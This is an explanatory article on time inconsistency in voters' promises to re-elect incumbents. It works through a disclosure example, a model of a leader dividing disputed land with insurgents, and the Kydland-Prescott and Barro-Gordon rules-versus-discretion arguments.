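# Time inconsistency in promised re-election: why voters may want to break the promise once they learn what the incumbent is like

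## What it means to promise re-election, and why voters may want to break the promise

In the theory of elections, a promise of re-election is time-inconsistent if keeping it is the voters' best plan before the incumbent acts but not afterwards. The main thing voters can offer a politician for doing what they want is another term, so they may gain by promising to re-elect an incumbent who acts in a certain way. But they may also learn from the act what sort of politician they have, and if the news is bad they will prefer somebody else. An incumbent who expects this has little reason to do what voters ask, so voters can lose the benefit of the promise even if they never break it.

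In game theory and political economy, a plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice at the outset but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out. Economists use *ex ante* for the time before the incumbent acts and *ex post* for the time after, when voters have seen the act and the election is due.

### Principal and agent

Economists describe an election as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012) gives two conditions for one person to be accountable to another. The first person must be understood to have an obligation to act on the second's behalf, and the second must be able to reward or punish the first for how he does it. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, and politicians to electorates. An employer can use raises, bonuses and warnings,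 but in the simplest election models the electorate can only re-elect the incumbent or remove him, and only on election day.

The electorate also consists of millions of principals, which Fearon counts as a separate difficulty. Most of the models set this difficulty aside and treat the electorate as a single decision-maker, "the voter". This is usually the median voter, the person whose views fall in the middle, so that the side she takes wins a majority.

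The literature distinguishes two things a voter may not know about the incumbent. Under moral hazard, she cannot see his effort or conduct and has to judge by results. Under adverse selection, she cannot see his type, a lasting trait such as ability or honesty. A model may include either or both. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) includes both, because good politicians always exert effort while opportunists may shirk. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Ramos, 2023) focuses on hidden effort and adds hidden types only in an extension. Another extension gives voters limited power to commit.

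In this literature, commitment is the power to fix a future decision now, so that it will be carried out even if it is unwelcome later. Its opposite is discretion, which Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, define as choosing the best decision given the current situation. That paper is about economic policy, but the same terms are now used for elections. Stokey (2003) summarizes the distinction in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*: "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence." A voter with discretion chooses the candidate she expects to serve her better from election day on, regardless of what she said two years earlier.

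In the models, a promise of re-election usually takes the form of a re-election standard. The voter says she will re-elect the incumbent if policy or performance reaches a certain level. The promise matters only if the incumbent, when choosing what to do, can count on her to apply that standard.

Theorists compare three outcomes to work out how much the voter loses by being unable to commit. Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak (2022), in *A Model of Conflict and Leadership*, set them out for a leader who divides disputed land with insurgents. The first best is the most the voter could get if she knew the incumbent's type and could fit the bargain to it, within what the incumbent would accept. The second best is the most she could get if she didn't know the type but could commit. If she neither knows the type nor can commit, the outcome is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium,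 each choice is best when it is made, given beliefs that people update by Bayes' rule (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) as they watch what others do. The voter therefore keeps a promise in equilibrium only if she still wants to when the election arrives.

### A small example

Suppose half of all incumbents are good and half are bad, and only the incumbent knows which he is. He can govern openly, say by publishing the accounts and letting auditors in. Governing openly raises the voter's payoff by 3, because it stops waste, and lowers the incumbent's by 1, whatever his type. Anyone who reads the accounts learns whether he is good or bad.

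The voter then decides whether to re-elect the incumbent. A second term is worth 5 to either type of incumbent. To the voter, it is worth 2 if the incumbent is good and 0 if he is bad. A challenger is worth 1 to her, the average of 2 and 0, because he comes from the same mixed pool. If she is indifferent, she replaces the incumbent.

Suppose the voter promises to re-elect anyone who acts openly, and keeps her word. Both types now give up 1 to gain 5, so both act. The voter gets 3 from the act every time. The second term is worth 2 to her half the time and 0 the other half, or 1 on average, so her expected total is 4.

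By election day, the accounts have been published and the voter already has the 3. If the accounts show that the incumbent is good, she is happy to re-elect him. If they show that he is bad, keeping her promise gets her 0 and breaking it gets her 1, so she does better to break it. If incumbents believed her promise and she then broke it when the incumbent was bad, she would average 4.5 over both types.

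The voter averages 4.5 only if the bad incumbent believes her promise. Opening the books lowers his payoff by 1 and reveals that he is bad, so he loses the office and ends up with −1, when keeping them shut would have left him with 0. A bad incumbent who can work out what the voter will want on election day therefore keeps them shut. A good incumbent still opens them, because they will show that he is good and the voter will want to keep him with or without a promise. The voter gets 3 + 2 = 5 from a good incumbent. With a bad one, she gets nothing from the books and 1 from the challenger who replaces him, so her average is 3.

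| What happens to the promise | Voter's total with a good incumbent | Voter's total with a bad incumbent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes it, incumbents believe it, she keeps it | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 |
| She makes it, incumbents believe it, she breaks it | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4.5 |
| Nobody believes it | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 |

The bottom row is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Good incumbents open the books and bad ones do not, so a voter who sees closed books lowers her probability that the incumbent is good from one half to zero and replaces him. Nobody can gain by doing something else.

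The tie rule prevents an equilibrium in which neither type opens the books. If neither did, the voter would learn nothing, value the incumbent and the challenger at 1 each, and replace the incumbent. A good incumbent would then rather open the books and stay in office. If the voter instead settled ties in the incumbent's favour, there would be a second equilibrium in which neither type opens the books, both stay in office, and the voter gets 1.

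The problem arises only with bad incumbents. Suppose *b* is the value of the open act, here 3, and *d* is what the voter loses by keeping a bad incumbent instead of taking the challenger, here 1. A kept promise is better for her than a disbelieved one if *b* is greater than *d*, because she then gains more from a bad incumbent's first term than she loses in his second. She will want to break the promise if *d* is greater than zero. So she wants to make a promise that she will later want to break whenever *d* is between zero and *b* and the incumbent would rather perform the open act and win a second term than do neither. With half of incumbents bad, commitment is worth (*b* − *d*)/2 = 1 to her, and breaking a believed promise would gain her *d*/2 = 0.5.

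Making the second term more valuable to the incumbent does not help the voter. Even if it were worth 500, the voter would still get 3, because the bad incumbent does not expect to receive any of it. Duggan (2017), in *Term limits and bounds on policy responsiveness in dynamic elections*, finds something similar in a much richer model with a two-term limit. What he calls the commitment problem of voters limits the effort politicians can be expected to make, even when they care intensely about holding office.

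The 4 is the second best only among promises without a lottery. A bad incumbent loses 1 by acting and gains 5 if re-elected, so any chance of re-election above one in five is enough to make him act. A voter who could bind herself to re-elect exposed bad incumbents with a probability just over one fifth, and good ones for certain, would average almost 4.4. She would need commitment for this as well, because she would want to ignore the draw whenever it favoured a bad incumbent.

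### What makes the promise fail

Because elections follow a calendar, the incumbent has to act first and rely on the voter's promise to re-elect him later. If the act and the second term could be exchanged at the same instant, the voter would have no later chance to reconsider. Reversing the order would not help, because an incumbent who already had his second term would see no reason to spend 1 on opening the books.

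For the voter to want to break her promise, the act must also reveal information that counts against an incumbent who did what she asked. If the published accounts left the odds that the incumbent is good at one half, he and the challenger would be worth the same to her. She would then lose nothing by keeping her word, though she would have to settle ties in favour of her promise. News that the incumbent is good does no harm, since it only makes her more eager to keep him.

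For the same reason, hidden types do not always create the conflict. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) report the standard argument that voting purely on past performance is a poor plan because forward-looking voters always choose the candidate from whom they expect more. They note an exception when types differ in whether the politician is tempted to shirk at all, as in their own model. The politician whom voters want to punish for bad behaviour is then also the one they want to replace. In the example with the accounts, by contrast, voters want to replace the bad incumbent even though he has behaved well.

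The voter lacks the power to bind herself, and knowing more about incumbents would not make up for that. Suppose she knew every incumbent's type but still could not commit. She would keep the good ones and replace the bad ones whatever they did, so neither would open the books. Her average would be (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, half of what she gets when types are hidden, because good incumbents in the example then act openly to show their type. It does not follow that she should wish to know less. If she knew the types and could also commit, she would strike the same bargain with both and get 4 again, so in this example the first best and the second best coincide (again leaving lotteries aside).

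The voter must also be free to choose again, and no court enforces an electorate's promises. *Voters’ commitment problem and reforms in welfare programs* uses this to explain why a vote-seeking government might cut or reform welfare against the median voter's wishes. It argues that voters judge governments by the economy, so in a recession they cannot credibly commit to re-elect a government for leaving the programmes alone. One possible result is that the government goes ahead with the reform. Here the voters' freedom to choose again undermines the promise because of the state of the economy, not because any act reveals the incumbent's type.

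### The voter's tastes do not change

People also break plans because they come to want something different. Someone may prefer 505 dollars in 366 days to 500 dollars in 365 days, and then, a year later, take the 500 immediately rather than wait another day for the 505. The classic treatment is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). The remedy is to restrain the later self, whose preferences have changed. Kydland and Prescott mention a related case from the economist Robert Pollak, in which successive generations rank the outcomes differently.

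The voter in the example has the same preferences from the first day to the last. She values the open act at 3 and the three possible second terms at 2, 0 and 1. She is not short-sighted either. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers who choose afresh at each date also take the whole future into account and still end up with a worse result. Tesfatsion, in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, notes that the problem can arise even when preferences don't change and everyone has perfect foresight.

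The voter's information changes, but that doesn't fully explain why she may want to break her promise. She knew from the start that half of those she promised to keep would turn out bad, and she wanted to make the promise anyway because it would get them to open the books. By election day the books are open, so the promise can no longer help her, and keeping it would mean re-electing the incumbent even if he is bad. In a later chapter on taxation, Kydland and Prescott describe the general pattern as a calculation: solve the planning problem again after the first period, taking past decisions as given, and the answer no longer matches the original plan. For the voter, the first solution is "keep whoever acts openly" and the second is "keep him if he is good".

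### Voters' promises and politicians' promises

Most discussion of broken political promises concerns candidates who say one thing before an election and do another after it. In that case the voter acts first, by electing the candidate, and has to trust him to follow through. Promised re-election reverses these roles. In *Partially Revealing Campaign Promises*, Panova (2017) starts from the fact that no legal restraint stops an incumbent from breaking a campaign promise, and she treats such promises as cheap talk, meaning costless, non-binding statements. She argues that they can still influence voters because they partly reveal which policies the candidate prefers. The policy he then chooses in office is a second, costly signal of his type.

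In *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, a survey of the field, Duggan and Martinelli (2017) discuss the commitment problems of politicians and of voters, and conclude that repeated elections ease both. The two problems are linked, because the obvious way to make candidates keep their campaign promises is to threaten to vote out those who break them, and voters may be unable to commit to that threat. At the next election, they will not want to carry it out if the promise-breaker looks better than the challenger.

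## A worked model: a leader who negotiates over land

In the model of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, an elected leader can divide disputed land with insurgents in any proportion, and voters have to infer his ability from the division he picks. In the earlier example with the accounts, the incumbent had only two choices, and anyone who read the books learned his type. The land model makes it possible to calculate which promises voters would want to keep, and what policy they get when they would not want to keep the promise they would most like to make.

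### The set-up

The leader keeps an amount of land *y* for the citizens and cedes the rest to the insurgents. The voter sees the division and either re-elects him or replaces him with a newcomer. The violence comes after the election, and whoever holds office by then has to deal with it. Under an office holder of ability θ, it costs the voter

*y*² / (2(1 + θ)).

Keeping twice as much land therefore quadruples the cost, and the cost under an office holder of ability 1 is half that under one of ability 0. Abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leader knows his own ability, but the voter does not, and nobody knows the newcomer's. The newcomer inherits the division of land and cannot reverse it.

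The voter's payoff is the land minus the harm from the violence. The leader has the same payoff, plus rents *r* from office if he wins a second term, and he still cares about land and violence after he leaves. We assume for now that he values land exactly as the voter does.

On election day, the voter compares the leader with a newcomer of unknown ability. The average of 1/(1 + θ) over all abilities from 0 to 1 is ln 2, about 0.693, so the expected cost under a newcomer is 0.693*y*²/2. A leader of ability 1/ln 2 − 1, about 0.443, would produce the same cost. That is a little below the average ability of 0.5, because below-average ability raises the cost more than equally above-average ability lowers it.

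### Who meets a standard and who gives up

Suppose the voter says she will re-elect any leader who keeps at least *z*. A leader who doesn't intend to meet this standard expects a newcomer to manage the conflict, so he chooses *y* to maximize *y* − 0.693*y*²/2. His best choice is 1/ln 2, about 1.443, which gives him a payoff of 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.721. His own ability doesn't affect either number, because he won't be in office to use it.

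If he keeps exactly *z* instead, he gets *z* − *z*²/(2(1 + θ)) + *r*. This beats 0.721 when

1 + θ > *z*² / (2(*z* + *r* − 0.721)).

The inequality gives a lower cut-off for ability, below which leaders give up on meeting the standard. The upper cut-off is *z* − 1. A leader who is sure of a second term maximizes *y* − *y*²/(2(1 + θ)) by keeping 1 + θ. If his ability is above *z* − 1, he would keep more than *z* anyway, so the standard makes no difference to him.

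For example, with *r* = 0.2 and a standard of 1.691, leaders with abilities below 0.222 keep 1.443 and lose office. Those between 0.222 and 0.691 keep exactly 1.691. Leaders above 0.691 keep 1 + θ, which reveals their ability.

### What the voter could get with commitment

If the voter knew the leader's ability, she would want a leader with ability above 0.443 to stay in office and keep 1 + θ, which would give her (1 + θ)/2. She would want a weaker leader to keep 1.443 and leave office, which would give her 0.721. Her average payoff across all abilities in this first best is 0.799.

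Without rents from office (*r* = 0), the voter gets the first best even though she can't observe the leader's ability or commit to a re-election rule. The leader then wants a second term only if he would manage the conflict better than a newcomer, so weak leaders leave voluntarily. Problems arise when leaders value office for its own sake, because weak leaders will then take a tougher line to keep it.

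A voter who can commit can choose any standard. Her average payoff combines 0.721 from leaders who give up, *z* − *z*²/(2(1 + θ)) from those who just meet the standard, and (1 + θ)/2 from those who exceed it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues find the best standard by computer because the equations have no simple general solution.

She could also set no standard and treat all leaders alike. Replacing everyone gives her 0.721, and re-electing everyone gives her 0.75, the average of (1 + θ)/2. Re-electing everyone is better because a leader who is sure of his job divides the land according to his ability, so a weak leader cedes more and has less violence to manage. Leaders who will be replaced all keep the same amount of land, 1.443, because none of them knows who will take over.

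As *r* rises, more weak leaders are willing to meet any given standard. The voter has to raise the standard to keep them out, and then abler leaders also keep more land than they should. The best standard gives her 0.774 at *r* = 0.2 and just over 0.750 at *r* = 0.3, but only 0.737 at *r* = 0.35, where she would do better to promise re-election to everyone, which gives her 0.75.

### Where the promise breaks

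Suppose *r* = 0.35 and every leader believes that he will stay in office whatever he does. Each leader keeps 1 + θ, so the voter can work out his ability, θ, by subtracting 1 from the land he has kept. The division is now fixed, and she has the same *y* whether she keeps him or not. Her choice affects only the cost of the violence, which is *y*²/(2(1 + θ)) under him and 0.693*y*²/2 under a newcomer. She therefore prefers the newcomer whenever 1/(1 + θ) is greater than 0.693, which means whenever the leader's ability is below 0.443.

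A leader of ability 0.2, for example, keeps 1.2. If the voter re-elects him, violence reduces her payoff by 1.44/2.4 = 0.60, leaving her with 0.60. If she replaces him, the expected loss is 0.693 × 1.44/2, or about 0.50, leaving her with 0.70. She therefore gains 0.10 by breaking her promise to re-elect him, even though he did what she hoped a weak leader would do.

A leader who foresees this won't keep 1.2. He could give up on re-election, keep 1.443 and get 0.721. But he gets more by meeting the equilibrium standard, which is 1.802 at *r* = 0.35, because his payoff is then 1.802 − 1.353 + 0.35, or about 0.80. So he negotiates much too toughly for someone of his ability and stays in office, and the voter gets 0.45 from him.

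| What happens to the promise to re-elect everyone | Land kept by the leader of ability 0.2 | His payoff | Voter's payoff from him | Voter's average over all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe it, she keeps it | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Leaders believe it, she breaks it | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.789 |
| Nobody believes it | 1.802 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.737 |

The averages rank in the same order as in the example with the accounts. If the voter broke a promise that the leader had believed, she would average 0.789, close to the first best of 0.799. She would fall short because the weak leaders she replaces have kept 1 + θ, which suits their own abilities better than a newcomer's.

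In the earlier example, the bad incumbent lost office when nobody believed the promise. Here, the leader of ability 0.2 still wins re-election, as does every leader with ability above 0.135. The voter's inability to commit changes what leaders do much more than it changes which leaders stay in office.

### Which standards are credible

In equilibrium, the voter re-elects the leader of ability 0.2, even though she would replace him if she knew his ability. She can't tell him apart from the others who keep exactly 1.802, so she has to judge the whole group by its average. A standard *ŷ* is credible if she would rather keep a leader drawn from that group than take a newcomer.

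The land is the same in both cases, so only the cost matters. The expected cost of keeping the leader is *ŷ*²/2 times the average of 1/(1 + θ) among leaders who just meet the standard. The expected cost of replacing him is *ŷ*²/2 times ln 2. She keeps him if

the average of 1/(1 + θ) among those who just meet the standard is at most ln 2.

Because abilities are spread evenly, this average has a simple formula. If θ₁ is the lower cut-off and θ₂ the upper one, the condition becomes

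ln((1 + θ₂)/(1 + θ₁)) / (θ₂ − θ₁) ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.6931.

Nothing more is needed. If the group as a whole is at least as good as a newcomer, its most able member must have an ability of at least 0.443, and leaders who exceed the standard are even more able. The leaders who gave up must then be worse than a newcomer on average, so the voter is willing to replace them.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' published cases fit this condition. The standards below are the three-decimal values from their appendix, and the payoffs and the last column follow from the formulas above.

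| Rents *r* | Best promise with commitment | Voter's payoff with commitment | Credible standard | Voter's payoff without commitment | Cut-offs at the credible standard | Average of 1/(1 + θ) among those who just meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.691 | 0.774 | 1.691 | 0.774 | 0.222 and 0.691 | 0.6925 |
| 0.3 | 1.759 | 0.750 | 1.768 | 0.750 | 0.161 and 0.768 | 0.6930 |
| 0.35 | Re-elect everyone | 0.750 | 1.802 | 0.737 | 0.135 and 0.802 | 0.6931 |

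At *r* = 0.2, the best standard passes the test, so the voter loses nothing by being unable to commit. At *r* = 0.3, she would like to set the standard at 1.759, but the average would be 0.6960 and she would want to replace the leaders who met it, so she has to raise the standard to 1.768. Her payoff hardly changes because the two standards are close together. The loss becomes noticeable only at *r* = 0.35, where she would like to re-elect everyone but can't commit to doing so.

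These examples match the ln 2 condition and an ability threshold of 1/ln 2 − 1, but not the credibility condition (equation 10) or the threshold of 1/ln 2 printed in the paper.

### Why the credible standard makes policy more hawkish

Raising the standard increases the average ability of the leaders who just meet it. Some of the weakest give up, and abler leaders who would have kept slightly more land than the old standard required now just meet the new one. At *r* = 0.3, raising the standard from 1.759 to 1.768 moves the group's lower cut-off from 0.157 to 0.161 and its upper cut-off from 0.759 to 0.768. That is just enough to make the voter willing to re-elect leaders in this group.

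Lowering the standard has the opposite effect, so the voter can't respond to high rents by being more lenient with leaders, even when she would like to. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues find that the credible standard is never below the best standard with commitment, and that it rises with *r*. When voters and leaders value land equally, the credible standard rises from 1.443 at *r* = 0 to 1.834 at *r* = 0.4. By the same formulas, when *r* is slightly above 0.4, the best credible standard gives the voter less than the 0.721 she would get from replacing every leader.

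The paper's term for this result is "hawkish drift", meaning that every re-elected leader keeps at least as much land as he would in the first best, and some keep more. It can also happen when the voter can commit. At *r* = 0.2, the voter deliberately sets a standard that makes middling leaders too tough, because it also gets rid of the weakest ones. When rents are high, the lack of commitment rules out the gentler alternatives.

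The damage at *r* = 0.35 looks slight, since the voter gets 0.737 instead of 0.75, less than 2 per cent lower. Compared with re-electing everyone, she gains 0.025 on average from removing leaders below 0.135, but loses 0.038 because leaders between 0.135 and 0.802 all keep 1.802, regardless of what they can handle.

The expected cost of the violence rises by 38 per cent, from 0.75 to about 1.04, which is much more than those figures suggest. Most of this increase doesn't show up in the voter's payoff because she also has more land, 1.77 on average instead of 1.5. The insurgents have correspondingly less, but her payoff doesn't include their losses.

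### Leaders who are more hawkish or dovish than the voter

The model lets leaders differ in ideology as well as ability. A hawk with ideology 1.1 values each unit of land at 1.1 times its value to the voter, and a leader with ideology 0.9 values it at 0.9 times. The hawk keeps 1.1(1 + θ) units of land if he is sure of a second term, and 1.1/ln 2, about 1.587, if he expects to lose office. Suppose the voter knows the hawk's ideology but still has to guess his ability.

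With hawks, the best promise and the credible one come apart at much lower rents. These are the standards from the authors' appendix for ideology 1.1:

| Rents *r* | Best standard with commitment | Credible standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.587 | 1.587 |
| 0.05 | 1.496 | 1.665 |
| 0.10 | 1.446 | 1.726 |
| 0.15 | 1.506 | 1.778 |
| 0.20 | 1.552 | 1.823 |
| 0.25 | 1.589 | 1.864 |

When rents rise from 0 to 0.05, a voter who can commit lowers her standard from 1.587 to 1.496. Under the old standard, leaders with abilities down to about 0.365 would qualify for re-election, though the weaker ones would have to keep more land than they otherwise would. The lower standard lets these weaker hawks keep less land, and hardly any more leaders qualify, since the cut-off moves only to 0.360. It no longer changes anyone's behaviour, because leaders above 0.360 would keep at least 1.496 anyway and the rest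 would rather hand over to a newcomer.

But leaders between 0.360 and 0.443 now reveal their abilities by the land they keep, and the voter wants to replace them, so the promise that restrained them is not credible. The credible standard rises to 1.665, at which these leaders either leave or join a group good enough on average to re-elect. The ln 2 condition applies unchanged, because the leader's ideology no longer affects the voter once the leader has divided the land.

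With commitment, the best standard starts to rise again between *r* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.15, as more weak hawks try to stay in office. From about *r* = 0.3, the voter does best to promise everyone re-election. Without commitment, the standard rises throughout. At *r* = 0.15 the two standards differ by 0.27, but the voter's payoff is only about 0.003 lower without commitment. Again, the two cases differ mostly in how much land the leader keeps and how much violence follows.

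Dovish leaders also adopt tough policies. At ideology 0.9 and *r* = 0, the best standard is 1.559. Leaders with abilities between 0.484 and 0.732 keep exactly that much, although a dove of ability 0.6 would rather keep 1.44. He receives no rents when *r* = 0, but he meets the standard because he would rather manage a tough policy himself than leave a milder one to a newcomer who is probably less able. At *r* = 0.1, the standard rises to 1.713. At ideology 0.9, the best standard is credible for every value of *r* in the paper's table, which goes up to 0.35, so the voter can keep her promises to these doves.

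If the voter doesn't know the leader's ideology either, hawks have an advantage. When a leader keeps a lot of land, she can't tell whether he is able or just likes land. In one published example, leaders have ideology 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability and *r* is 0.15. The best standard the voter can commit to is 1.65. Doves meet it if their ability is above 0.278 and hawks if it is above 0.253, so about 72 per cent of doves and 75 per cent of hawks win a second term. The re-elected hawks are slightly less able on average than the re-elected doves.

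This is because meeting the standard lets a leader keep more land than he would if he gave up, and a hawk values the extra land more. This holds whenever *z* × ln 2 is greater than his ideology. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that all the standards in their simulations satisfy the condition. The credible standards do when rents are positive, but the standard of 1.496 listed for hawks in the table does not, since 1.496 × 0.693 is only 1.04.

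Hawks' advantage at the polls distinguishes this model from simpler ones. If conflict made all voters and politicians more hawkish in the same proportion, hawks would be no closer to the median voter than before and should do no better in elections. The model also differs from accounts in which a failing leader gambles on a war, because its leader knows his own ability and the state of the economy plays no part.

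### Settlements by third parties

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a neutral body such as the United Nations could help by getting leaders to accept settlements it proposes. *Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay and Oak 2010), an earlier version of the model, had already suggested that mediation might improve welfare. The argument is that voters would gain if they could commit to re-electing every incumbent, and that constraining the leader may be a substitute for that commitment.

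A settlement imposed by a third party wouldn't necessarily help the voter. The third party doesn't act in the model, so we have to work out its effect from the same formulas. Suppose it imposes one division on every leader, regardless of ability. The voter then learns nothing about the leader from the division, so she has no reason to prefer either the leader or a newcomer. The best such division keeps 1.443 and gives her 0.721, which is less than the 0.737 she gets in equilibrium at *r* = 0.35. But the expected cost of the violence would fall from about 1.04 to 0.72, and the insurgents would get more land, so an outsider who cared about both sides might still favour the settlement.

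The third party could do better by basing the settlement on the leader's ability. If it knew his ability, it could assign him 1 + θ, and his fear of losing office would no longer affect the division. But only he knows it. If the settlement reveals what he tells the third party, he has the same reason to exaggerate his ability there as he has to impress the voters.

There is better evidence for a related idea, that leaders use outsiders as cover for concessions they would find hard to defend at home. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, studied nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to go to an international court or arbitrator when they were highly accountable to domestic opponents and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public. This roughly fits the land model, since voters have less reason to take a concession as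 a sign of weakness if a court ordered it.

Justwan and Fisher (2017), in *International Adjudication and Public Opinion in Territorial Disputes*, tested how the public responds in an online experiment that gave 494 Indian respondents a fictitious border dispute. Respondents were more willing to support concessions when an international court was involved, and the court also affected how fair they thought the compromise was. There was no evidence that it made them less worried about commitment problems. Greater support for a concession also doesn't show that voters stop using it to judge the leader's ability, which the model requires.

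The kind of third party seems to matter. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, found that arbitration and court rulings strongly increased concessions by both sides, including large one-sided ones. Mediation increased only minor concessions, and only by the challenger. A mediator like the one Bandyopadhyay and Oak had in mind may therefore be too weak. Stronger third parties are hard to find, since arbitrators usually can't enforce their decisions in international conflicts, as Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) point out in *Mediation and Peace*.

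Mediated settlements can also have a time-inconsistency problem. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) examines international crises from 1918 to 2001 and argues that mediators help the parties reach agreement partly by creating artificial incentives. Once the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they had reached by themselves. Buzard and Horne (2024) use a formal model to look for ways a mediator could guarantee promised concessions. In both cases the doubtful promises are those the disputants make to each other, so a mediator who solved that problem would still leave voters free to dismiss the leader who signed.

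### How much depends on the assumptions

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues chose the cost formula and the even spread of abilities because they make the calculations manageable. In an appendix, they derive the formula from a story in which members of the insurgent group either work or join the insurgency, and an able leader is more likely to defuse the insurgency. With their numbers, the whole group has joined by the time *y* reaches about 1.41, and every standard in the tables above is higher than that. Assuming fewer recruits who each do more damage would fix this problem, but it would not independently support the model's results to three decimal places.

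Some results are more robust. When leaders share the voter's preferences, re-electing everyone is at least as good for her as replacing everyone under any cost formula, because each leader who stays can fit the policy to his own ability. And as long as abler leaders prefer to keep more land, a leader can look able by keeping more land. The paper shows that this second result still holds if random shocks affect the cost of conflict, or if ability also helps a leader run the economy, but it does not recalculate how much the voter loses in those cases.

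They also consider only rules with a single cut-off, under which the voter re-elects everyone who keeps at least a certain amount. If she can commit, she might do better with a more complicated rule or a lottery, as in the example with the accounts. Her best payoff with commitment at *r* = 0.35 is therefore at least 0.75.

The model also assumes that the voter decides before any violence has happened, so she can judge the leader only by the division. In a long conflict she would have seen the leader deal with attacks, and a weak leader would find it harder to seem able by taking a tough line. The assumption that the newcomer cannot reopen the settlement is strong too, at least for a ceasefire line or a policy on settlements that the next government could change.

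The model has only two periods, so nobody faces another election after the first. The voter therefore can't build a reputation for keeping her word, and the newcomer has no reason to impress her. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conjecture that policy would remain hawkish over an infinite horizon, even though weak leaders would gradually drop out of the pool. They also expect, again without proof, that moderates would be less willing to stand for office if elections favour hawks.

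They also do not test the model on data, although studies of term-limited leaders bear on it. They offer suggestive examples instead. Ehud Olmert, as Israeli prime minister, launched a ground invasion of Lebanon in 2006. In 2008, when he no longer faced re-election, he said that Israel would have to withdraw from almost all the territories. They also write that Benjamin Netanyahu's hawkish policy brought him electoral victory, and the University of Birmingham's press release, *Global conflicts inflamed by election-seeking 'hawkish' politicians, study finds* (2022), repeats the claim. But they describe their evidence for the success of hawks as casual, and a leader who wins after taking a hard line may have won for other reasons.

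## Rules versus discretion in economic policy

Governments can have the same trouble keeping promises that voters do. A government announces a policy, people make decisions based on what they expect the government to do, and by then it would rather do something else. In an election, the voter makes the promise, as the government does in this example, and the incumbent, like the public, has to act before he knows whether she will keep it.

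### Why the best choice at each date can be a bad plan

Kydland and Prescott argued against planning economic policy with optimal control theory, a mathematical technique for steering a system over time. Under this method, the planner chooses the best action at each date, given the current state of the system, and expects to choose in the same way later. This works for a rocket, whose position today does not depend on where its controllers will steer it tomorrow, but it fails for an economy, because firms decide whether to build a factory this year partly based on the taxes they expect next year.

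They prove the point with two periods. Suppose the government chooses policies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂, and society's payoff *S* depends on all four. The public chooses *x*₁ with an eye to the *p*₂ it expects. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is in the past, so the government considers only how *p*₂ affects *S* directly and through *x*₂. A government that could fix *p*₂ at the outset would also count

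(effect of *p*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of *x*₁ on *S*, including its effect through *x*₂).

The two governments choose the same policy only if this product is zero, meaning that either later policy has no influence on earlier decisions or those decisions make no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date given what has already happened, so the policy they call consistent is usually the worse one.

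Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. Once people have built houses there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. If people knew that the government would never protect the area, they would stay away, and the government would never have to build dams or refuse to build them.

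Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously propose abolishing each patent as soon as the invention appeared. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, which means comparing rules by the behaviour they produce. Kydland and Prescott complain that economists did not think about inflation in the same way.

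Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that uses a tax credit to stabilize investment and keeps recalculating its policy. Each time, the government picks the policy that would be best if firms kept responding as they did before. Firms then adapt to the new policy, economists re-estimate how firms behave, and the government calculates again. The process usually settled on a policy, but they could always find a simple rule that did better. In one case the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was doing decidedly worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another the process never settled, and each round made the fluctuations larger.

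### The inflation example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduce the inflation problem to one formula. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, the policymaker's loss is

½*a*π² − *b*(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises faster and faster as inflation increases. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. When inflation is higher than wage contracts allowed for, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the $8 billion it raised by creating money that year.

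People form their expectations first, and the policymaker then treats those expectations, πᵉ, as fixed. A little more inflation adds *a*π to the cost and *b* to the benefit, so he raises inflation until *a*π = *b*, which gives π = *b*/*a* whatever people expected. If *a* and *b* are both 1, he chooses inflation of 1.

Suppose he promises zero inflation. If people believe him and he keeps his word, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If they believe him and he then chooses 1, the loss is ½ − 1 = −0.5, which is better than zero. But people who know the formula can work out that he will choose 1, so they expect 1. Inflation of 1 then surprises no one, and the loss is 0.5.

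These outcomes rank in the same order as those in the accounts example, where good incumbents disclose the accounts and bad ones do so only if they trust the voter's promise.

| What happens to the promise | Voter's average payoff in the accounts example (higher is better) | Policymaker's loss in the inflation example (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People believe it, and the promiser breaks it | 4.5 | −0.5 |
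| People believe it, and the promiser keeps it | 4 | 0 |
| Nobody believes it | 3 | 0.5 |

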